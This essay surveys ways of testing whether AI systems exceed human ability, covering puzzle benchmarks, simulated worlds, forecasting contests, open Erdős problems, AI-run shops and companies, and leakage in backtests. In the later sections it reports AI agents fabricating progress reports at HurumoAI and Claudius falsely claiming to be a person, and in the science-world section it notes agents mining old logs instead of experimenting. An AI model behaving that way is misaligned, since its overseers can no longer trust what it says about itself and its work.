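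Few benchmarks have been beaten this quickly, and some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there's no proof that it did. The article also cites Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 did very well on a Witness game with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

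The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier tests. *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on a puzzle from the previous version. The model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, though its prompt mentioned neither. A model can therefore be familiar with a type of game even when the game itself is secret. The examiner can keep the answers out of the training data, but once the format is public, a developer can generate millions of practice puzzles in the same style. The foundation now makes its secret games unlike its public ones, which should help, but the Witness results suggest that examiners will also have to keep inventing new kinds of game.

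### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the semi-private games. The harness caused the difference, which followed a dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize over how much information a model should retain.

ARC Prize originally wanted no harness, on the grounds that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special help with a new task. In one game in its early tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built. In another game, it scored 0% either way. The harness contained strategies that worked for some games, so the high score partly reflected the researchers' intelligence.

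The simulator records every move and the model's reasoning, so examiners can study why a model failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the two models' reasoning on every public game against a written strategy for winning that game. The analysis prompted OpenAI to examine GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and OpenAI blamed two features of the test. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

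OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. This score isn't comparable to Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the harder semi-private games, although some coverage presented it as a win over Opus 5.

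ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said harnesses built for the benchmark are not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are fair. He acknowledged that allowing such settings makes companies harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

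By September, ARC Prize was reporting results under two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Under the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives Astra's scores and costs on the semi-private games, taken from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. "Reasoning effort" sets how much the model thinks before it acts.

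| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

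Memory mattered more than reasoning effort here. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same interface. With the Provider Adapter, a gap between two models might come from the companies' memory software. TNW admits that its launch coverage wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which Sol earned in the Standard harness. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%, which is still a large improvement on Sol's.

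However, an interface that discards a model's earlier reasoning may hurt OpenAI's models more than others, because OpenAI trains its models to rely on that reasoning. The 99.9% score is the better estimate of Astra's capability at these games, while the Standard score is better for ranking Astra against Opus 5.

Astra also played efficiently. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize was surprised that frontier models, once they understood a game, usually played about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it won. Astra recorded objects, coordinates and planned moves in a compact code that it invented as it played.

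People are still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game and its best Standard run about $475, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Forecasting the future of a game

Simulated worlds can also test forecasting without the long wait for real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight each other. The computer controls all the players. Lee and colleagues stop each game at turn 60 and turn its state into a report of about 300 lines, with tables, histories and maps. In one report, a civilisation called Komi has 19 cities and 261 gold.

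Software then generates questions about the rest of the game, such as "Will Komi have more than 25 cities at turn 240?" The forecaster sees only the report. The game continues to turn 270, and the outcomes provide the answers. Eleven worlds produced 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones. That is far more than the 785 an examiner would need to reliably detect a lead of 0.01, although questions about the same world aren't independent.

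Lee and colleagues use the Brier score for the yes-or-no questions. For the numerical ones, the forecaster gives five values, which it thinks the answer has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below. The score for these is an extension of the Brier score called the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[outcome ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be x or less, and the bracket equals 1 if the outcome is x or less and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the squared errors of these probabilities over every possible x. As with the Brier score, lower is better.

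The models could read the reports almost perfectly, making very few errors on questions about turn 60 itself, but predicting the future was much harder. Among the nine models with complete results, average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for the best, GPT-5.1, to 0.313 for the worst. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so even the best model had only a modest advantage. The average across the nine models was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

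Lee and colleagues also tested whether models that forecast Freeciv well also forecast the real world well. They ranked 30 models on both and found a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The correlation was 0.63 for the nearest events, but for some of the middle distances it was too weak to distinguish from chance. A model that forecasts Freeciv well is therefore somewhat more likely to forecast real events well, but the relationship is too weak to justify choosing a model on that basis alone.

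The project has no useful human baseline yet. Ten people answered 24 of the numerical questions, and their combined forecast did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over all the options.

### Changing one thing and running it again

ForecastBench-Sim can also test predictions about what would happen if circumstances were different, which no historical test can do. Lee and colleagues copy the saved game at turn 60, change one thing, and let the altered copy run. In one trial they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold. The forecaster predicts what will happen after the change, and the researchers check the prediction against the altered game. Nobody can rerun the real world to get the same kind of answer about the Commonwealth Bank's voice bot.

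In both trials, all nine models forecast slightly better when told about the change. To check that the models weren't just reacting to the word "if", Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a version with a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The model was clearly responding to the change itself, but that hardly shows it understood what a republic would do.

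Random events in Freeciv complicate these comparisons, because two copies of a game can diverge for reasons unrelated to the government. Lee and colleagues suggest running each world many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often an event occurs. We could then compare a forecast of 30% with a true frequency of, say, 35%, whereas in the real world we observe only whether the event happened.

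Repeated runs would also produce many disasters. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of the same kind of question in which a model estimated the amount of gold that a civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. For the turns furthest ahead, the treasury fell below that amount about half the time. Detecting this kind of overconfidence about rare losses would take decades of recessions if we had only real data.

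### Discovering the laws of an invented world

Simulation can get around the main obstacle to the Einstein test, which is that modern models have read about general relativity. An examiner can invent a universe with different laws and see whether the AI discovers them. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) at ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five rules, designed to mislead ordinary scientific intuition. They haven't published the rules, to keep them out of future training data.

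The AI scientist, Albert, is a language model in a harness that divides the work into roles. One role proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third carries out the experiment using three to six fictitious instruments. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours pass. Other language models then count how many of the true rules the theory contains, and people check many of the results.

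GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemical ones. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules. The models had never seen the rules, so the successes are good evidence against the view that a language model can only repeat what it has read. They aren't evidence that a model could match Einstein, because the worlds are small, with few rules, and Albert knew that there were laws to find.

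The scoring was also generous. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and kept its best result, which shows what the model can do but not how reliably it does it. They didn't subtract points for false rules, so a model could add several wrong guesses without lowering its score. They compared the models with each other rather than with human scientists, so the results can't show superhuman ability.

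In some early runs, old logs were visible, and some of the AI agents searched them for evidence from previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, because a sensible scientist would read old lab notes too, but it ruined the comparison between runs. They now isolate each run. Leakage can therefore happen in a simulator too, but the examiner controls the whole environment and can prevent it.

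In another test, the AI had to mix 40 ingredients to make the best possible material, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered its score. Rowstron and Chadha repeated this 50 times for each model and setup, which would be very expensive in a real laboratory. Letting the models write their own programs didn't reliably help. With that ability, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

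### Simulated companies

The store chain's AI executive would face a messier world than any of these. The 2024 Cambridge experiment with a simulated car industry came closer to that world. People and GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, each played the chief executive of a car company. Vlamis reports in *AI Largely Beat Human CEOs in an Experiment* that 344 people took part, including college students and senior executives from a South Asian bank. The goal was to raise the company's market value for as long as possible without being fired by a virtual board.

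GPT-4o beat the human players on most measures, including profit, product design, inventory and pricing. Players designed cars by choosing among 250,000 combinations of features. The researcher Hamza Mudassir told Vlamis that the AI's cars were significantly better than the humans'. He thought that people's own taste in cars hindered them, while the AI looked for what customers wanted.

Then the simulator produced a shock like the COVID-19 pandemic, and GPT-4o handled it badly. The board fired GPT-4o sooner than it fired the human players. An examiner who tested only calm markets would have concluded that GPT-4o was the better executive. Learning this in a real company would have required a real pandemic, and many people might have lost their jobs as a result.

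GPT-4o is now very old, so its failure is weak evidence about current models. Newer models still struggle to run simulated companies, and none matched the rule-following program in CEO-Bench. But CEO-Bench simulates a different kind of business, so its results don't show whether current models would still fail the way GPT-4o did. The Cambridge researchers could find out by having a current model run the same car company twice, once with the pandemic and once without.

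## The case for testing in the real world

The claim that an AI system would run a company better than any living executive is about real companies. If the AI does well on a historical case or in a simulated market, the tester still has to argue that it would do well at a real company. Having it run an actual business removes the need for that argument.

Tests on future events also avoid leakage. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, says its questions resist contamination because nobody knows the answers when the AI systems submit their forecasts.

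Real businesses also run into problems that no programmer would think to put in a simulator. An engineer at Anthropic asked the AI running the office shop to agree on a price in advance for a large delivery of onions in January. Both that AI and the one managing it were ready to agree, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) gives such surprises as one reason for opening a real shop, since simulations "only get you so far".

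In a real-world test, the system can predict events without influencing them, solve a problem whose answer nobody knows, or act as an executive would. So far, AI systems have done much better at prediction than at running businesses.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing an AI in the real world by giving it $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, the AI would do this through e-commerce, so it would presumably have to choose a product, find a supplier and attract buyers.

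In Suleyman's "modern Turing test", an AI has to make $1 million. A machine passes the original Turing test if people can't tell from conversation that it isn't human. Suleyman objects that passing the original "doesn't tell us anything about what the system can do or understand", or about whether it can plan ahead, which he considers key to human intelligence (Fortune, 2023). Chatbots can already imitate human writing. To make $1 million, an AI would have to carry out a plan over a long period, and its customers would have no reason to reward it for sounding human.

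He wants to measure what he calls "artificial capable intelligence", the ability to carry out complex tasks independently. According to Gizmodo, he thinks researchers should concentrate on near-term developments like this instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 charter combines the two ideas by defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On this view, if a system can do the work that people pay for, it doesn't matter whether it understands business in some deeper sense.

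Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million needs no judge, because the result is an amount of money that anyone can check. But many entrepreneurs have done the same, so the target isn't superhuman. Luck can also produce enormous returns. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at the forecasting start-up Preseen, using AI tools, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market.

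In 2023, Suleyman predicted that AI would be creating and selling products autonomously within two years. By 2025 an AI was selling products in Anthropic's office, but at a loss and with a lot of human help.

### Ranking ventures before the money arrives

Csaszar and colleagues' Kickstarter tournament shows how to run a prospective test carefully. The researchers chose 30 projects that had launched after the training cutoff of every model in the study. The models and people made their forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers archived them publicly before the results came in, so nobody could revise them afterwards.

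Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which covered each project's product, team and risks but left out its name, the money it had raised and any comments from backers. The 346 managers each made three comparisons, which the researchers combined into a single ranking. The three investors were students or recent graduates of a leading American business school, with experience in fields such as banking and venture capital. They ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, so that they couldn't consult an AI.

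The main score was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares a predicted ranking with the true one:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank, and n is the number of projects. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. The table also includes the typical error (the root mean square of d), which for 30 projects is about √(150 × (1 − ρ)) places. The last column is the total money raised by the forecaster's top five choices divided by the total raised by the true top five.

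| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 places | 52% | Under 50% |

The figure of 67% comes from the paper's results. Its introduction gives the best human roughly 60%, but 67% fits that investor's correlation better.

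Gemini's lead over the best investor narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Gemini is also more likely to have benefited from luck, because it was the best of 19 models, while the investor was the best of only three people. However, four versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky model. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only about 0.35, slightly below two of the three investors.

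The managers' ranking was barely better than chance, yet their top five projects captured 85% of the available money, far more than any investor's top five did. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, so finding the few big successes mattered much more than ordering the rest. A venture capitalist would care more about the share of money captured by the top five than about the correlation for the whole ranking.

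Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, using only the models. The correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models again did well. In the original test, human judgment didn't improve the best model's ranking. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the score to 0.67.

The tournament results do not show that the models are superhuman. In *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), Csaszar says that chess had champions such as Garry Kasparov to beat, but strategic foresight has no clearly identified top competitor. The tournament also did not test how well decisions are carried out. When a store chain buys a rival, for example, the outcome depends partly on how well its managers combine the two companies.

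### The first AI to win the Metaculus Cup

Forecasting contests have stronger human competition because regular entrants build track records. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast events over about four months. The summer 2026 questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers.

AI systems rose quickly in this contest. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a bot made by Metaculus came 37th of 551 entrants in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn. In spring 2026, a newer Metaculus bot came 33rd of 1,130, and Preseen's more specialised system came third. On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal cup for the first time, with other AIs in second and fifth place and people in third and fourth.

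Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimates that he spent under 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. His bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A bot built with so little time and money probably got much of its skill from the language models it used, which are also available to everyone else.

Entrants earn more points the longer their forecasts are close to the truth, which helps a system that can keep checking for news. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes how the company's system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. This is a real advantage over people, but a cup win may reflect thorough research as much as better judgment.

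The entrants also weren't necessarily the best human forecasters. In February 2026, Metaculus said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a separate set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* explains that parity here means a difference too small to distinguish statistically, and says tournament results are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. The evidence as of September 2026 suggests that the best AI forecasters are about level with the best people on short-term questions, but not clearly better.

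An executive also needs to know what will happen if the company takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year before it was published, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Newer systems have probably improved, but the experts consulted for the article still thought they were worse than top superforecasters.

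### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved mathematical problem is also protected from leakage, because no book or paper contains a complete answer. The examiner doesn't have to recruit human experts, since mathematicians have already tried the problem and failed.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test of 68 open conjectures that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. In August 2026, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from 652 that remained unsolved. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a human, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

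AI systems had solved open problems before FrontierMath Erdős, but Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". If a company announces ten solutions, we can't judge its system without knowing whether it tried twenty problems or two thousand. FrontierMath Erdős uses a list of problems fixed in advance and includes every failure in the results.

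Each model gets one attempt at each problem and stops when it has spent $300 on computing or worked for 72 hours. It can write programs and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but it has no internet access or human help. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that software can check every step.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's two solutions took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247. Its whole run, including the failures, cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

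In further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness, Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five. The total computing cost rose to over $220,000. One of the three was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest number in a set of a given size can be if every selection of numbers from the set has a different sum. Powers of two such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for large sets the improvement over powers of two could never exceed some fixed factor. Astra disproved this by showing how to build sets that beat any such factor.

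Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 problems solved by 29 October, many of them by proofs among the more than 700 that OpenAI released that month. This total includes everyone's solutions, however they found them, so it isn't comparable with Astra's score of 3%. But it shows how quickly a list of unsolved problems can shrink. Once the new proofs enter training data, examiners will have to remove those problems from tests of later models.

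The requirement to use Lean may also hide some ability, because a model might find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it. An earlier AI disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, largely because it relied on a known result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Solving even one of these problems is better evidence of superhuman ability than winning a forecasting cup, because mathematicians have studied most of them intensively for decades. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that some may still have easy solutions that everyone missed. They also point out that the test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them.

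### An AI shopkeeper

An AI that runs a business has to deal with customers, and some of them will try to take advantage of it. Anthropic's first *Project Vend* report describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the company's office shop, which had a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers in the office chat. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions to make a profit. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. This first phase lasted one month in early 2025, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*.

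Claudius made other mistakes besides its bad trade in tungsten cubes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It agreed to stop offering discount codes, then offered them again within days. It also claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to email Anthropic's security team when staff questioned this.

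This real-world test was partly artificial. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler. They were more patient than an ordinary shop's suppliers would have been. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails. The customers were real, but they worked for an AI company and tried from the beginning to make Claudius misbehave, which ordinary customers would have done less.

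Anthropic's second report, from December 2025, says the business had improved. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It rarely lost money over a week. Anthropic had shown it what each item cost, improved its web search and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic thinks these checks were among the most useful changes.

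Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, who set targets such as $15,000 in revenue for the quarter. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two AIs exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business may have improved despite Seymour. Both AIs ran on the same model, so Seymour shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

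Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and the staff who bought from the shop grew tired of haggling, so the higher profits don't show how much better the newer models are at running a shop. Claudius still needed people to stack the shelves and get it out of trouble. After a report of shoplifting, for instance, it tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Neither phase matched the original idea, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes as an AI running a business "entirely on its own, with no human input".

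Luna's store in San Francisco, which Andon Labs opened in April 2026, started with $100,000, the same amount as in Suleyman's test. Within five months it had lost a large part of that money instead of growing it towards the test's $1 million target. The comparison is a little unfair because Luna had to cover the costs of a physical shop.

Failures in office work can be less visible, because an AI can report work it never did. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI and filled nearly every position with AI, including senior executive roles. According to Dataconomy's *A reporter let AI agents run a fake company and chaos followed* (2025), the company was meant to build Sloth Surf, a web application that would waste time on the internet for its users. The AI staff quickly produced plans for development,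 user testing and marketing, but Ratliff found that much of the activity they reported "was all made up". An examiner who judged HurumoAI by its progress reports would have thought it was doing well, so a deployment test needs evidence that the AI can't make up, such as bank statements or the finished product.

### An AI chief executive

The start-up Skyfall plans to buy a small software business and put an AI in charge, which would be the closest experiment yet to the store-chain test. Companies have given AI systems the title of chief executive before. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* mentions Tang Yu, a virtual executive that the Chinese company NetDragon appointed to run a subsidiary in 2022, and a robot named Mika at the drinks company Dictador. Skyfall's goal of doubling revenue is at least measurable, and UNLEASH's *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing*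 reports that the start-up has promised to publish its failures. The experiment was still a plan when that article appeared on 29 July 2026.

Skyfall says its system simulates thousands of possible decisions and predicts how each would affect the business. Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* reports that Skyfall first tried the technology on RollerCoaster Tycoon, a video game about running an amusement park. Buying a company would therefore test both the AI's decisions and the simulator behind them. If the simulator predicted that a price rise would raise revenue by 10%, Skyfall could check that forecast against the company's accounts.

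Revenue is a poor target, however. A company can increase its revenue by selling at a loss, as Claudius did with tungsten cubes, or by spending heavily on advertising. Profit would be harder to inflate. It's also unclear how much of the work the AI would do. Gizmodo's article describes it as running "much of the company", and Skyfall's co-founder Kaheer Suleman says humans should always remain responsible in some capacity.

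UNLEASH's article supports the experiment and gives it a decent chance of success, but argues that a company this small hardly tests leadership. Sam Pasupalak, Skyfall's other co-founder, estimates that he spends more than half his time on operations, including budgeting, meetings and coordinating teams, but the article argues that coordinating people is the main part of a chief executive's job. In a large organisation, a good decision can fail because middle managers misunderstand it or staff quietly ignore it, and a business worth under $1 million has few people who could do either.

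This objection applies directly to the store chain, whose chief executive has to work through several hundred store managers. It weakens the evidence from a success more than the evidence from a failure. An AI that doubled the revenue of a small software company might still be unable to lead thousands of people, but one that couldn't run the small company would be a very unlikely choice to run the chain.

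## Whether knowledge of the outcome can be kept out of a historical test

A test on future events is safe from leakage, but a historical test uses events with known outcomes, and people have usually written a great deal about them. If an AI system predicts in a backtest that US unemployment will be above 8% in December 2009, it would get the same score whether it reasoned well about the banks or had read about the recession.

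### Three ways in

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the answer can reach the system through its training data, its searches and the examiner's choice of questions.

The usual precaution against a model remembering the outcome is to ask only about events after its stated training cutoff. But developers publish that date to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and later stages of training can add newer text. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. The model didn't identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, although officials didn't announce the meeting until 8 November. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have guessed, because newspapers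 were already discussing a visit in October. If it remembered the date from training, it would get a perfect score on this question in a backtest without any skill at forecasting diplomacy.

Searches restricted to pages from before an event can still reveal its outcome, because websites often update a page without changing its date. Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. When Paleka and colleagues searched for it and excluded everything after September, one result had a January date and mentioned the prize. A system that finds such a page can copy the answer instead of predicting it. Search engines also rank old pages using what people have learned since. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 brings up American politics, though the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol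 in 2021. Even if those pages are really old, a system can infer from their ranking what will matter later.

*ForecastGym* (2026) gives an idea of how much leaked information can distort a test. It tested three commercial search services with date filters switched on. Serper still returned pages dated after the cutoff, which made up 12% of its results. Exa removed those pages, but 61% of its results had no date, and Tavily gave no dates at all. Using Exa's filtered results, Google's Gemini had a Brier score of 0.080, far better than the betting market or any model using pages collected before the outcome.

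The third path is harder to notice. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If an examiner uses this question in 2025, the answer has to be no, because a yes couldn't have been settled yet. A system that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about the Queen's health. Paleka and colleagues found similar giveaways in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another.

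Questions that examiners write afterwards from news reports are worse, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate, admittedly subjectively, that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are this specific. Even simple classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

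### How much a leak is worth

A faint memory of the outcome helps a forecaster more than one might expect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that pulls the forecast part of the way towards the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is 0 if the system has learned nothing about the outcome and 1 if it remembers it perfectly. The pull shrinks the error to (1 − w) of its honest size, and because the Brier score squares errors,

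leaked squared error = (1 − w)² × honest squared error.

In the earlier example, the system gave unemployment above 8% a 30% chance, for a squared error of 0.49. A leak that fully revealed the outcome would reduce that error to zero, but one that moved the forecast only halfway to the correct answer, to 65%, would still reduce it by three quarters, to about 0.12.

To measure the effect of real leaks, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens, including news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's articles. Training on one article per question that included the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and training on sixteen improved it by about 0.04. One leaked article per question could therefore produce the whole 0.01 lead in the earlier example.

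With 64 articles per question, the benefit was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. This is a problem for backtesting because much of its appeal is that it can test a system on rare and surprising events such as the 2008 crisis.

Examiners often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, they conclude that it had memorised some answers. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions whose outcomes came after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model legitimately knows more about the period around its cutoff, and its knowledge then goes stale. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't distinguish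 this effect from leakage, however many questions the examiner asks.

### Saving the web before the outcome

The forecasting company FutureSearch deals with searches that leak the outcome by saving its own copy of the relevant web pages. According to its *Backtesting with LLMs*, the company's software collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages about each question while the question is still open. The system under test later searches only those pages, without internet access. The pages were chosen before anyone knew the outcome and can't be updated afterward. The first collection covered about 150 questions, and the second used around 15 million pages to cover about 1,500.

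This keeps the outcome out of the searches but not out of the model's memory, so the questions still have to be about events after the model's training cutoff. That usually leaves a window of a few months. FutureSearch could test a Claude model with a cutoff in summer 2025 on New York's mayoral election that November. To test on much earlier events, it would have to use an older model, which it says would be drastically worse.

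The method also can't be used for January 2008, because nobody was saving pages for AI forecasters then. An examiner has to collect the pages, wait for the outcome, and then reuse the questions until the answers appear in newer models' training data. This makes the method closer to a repeatable prospective test than to the historical test described earlier.

### Replaying prediction markets

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) builds such an archive after the fact from monthly copies of Reddit, which stay the same even when someone later edits or deletes a post. The archive holds about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit communities between January 2024 and January 2026. The questions come from Polymarket, where people bet on future events. For each market, the researchers set a cutoff no later than the day before it closed, and their software checks the time of every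 post against that cutoff before a model can read it.

They score each forecast against the outcome and compare it with Polymarket's price at the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can match human forecasters by copying their forecasts from the internet. Comparing with the price is useful because a system that only copies the market has no advantage over it.

Ye and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 216 markets, with and without the archive. All the models predated the events. Access to Reddit posts improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179. The posts helped most with sports and awards, which Reddit users discuss in detail, but made predictions about entertainment worse. Nearly all the entertainment questions asked whether a given song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and without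 the archive the models usually predicted no. With it, fans' enthusiastic posts led them to switch to yes. A search that leaked later information would have hidden this weakness by returning the chart itself.

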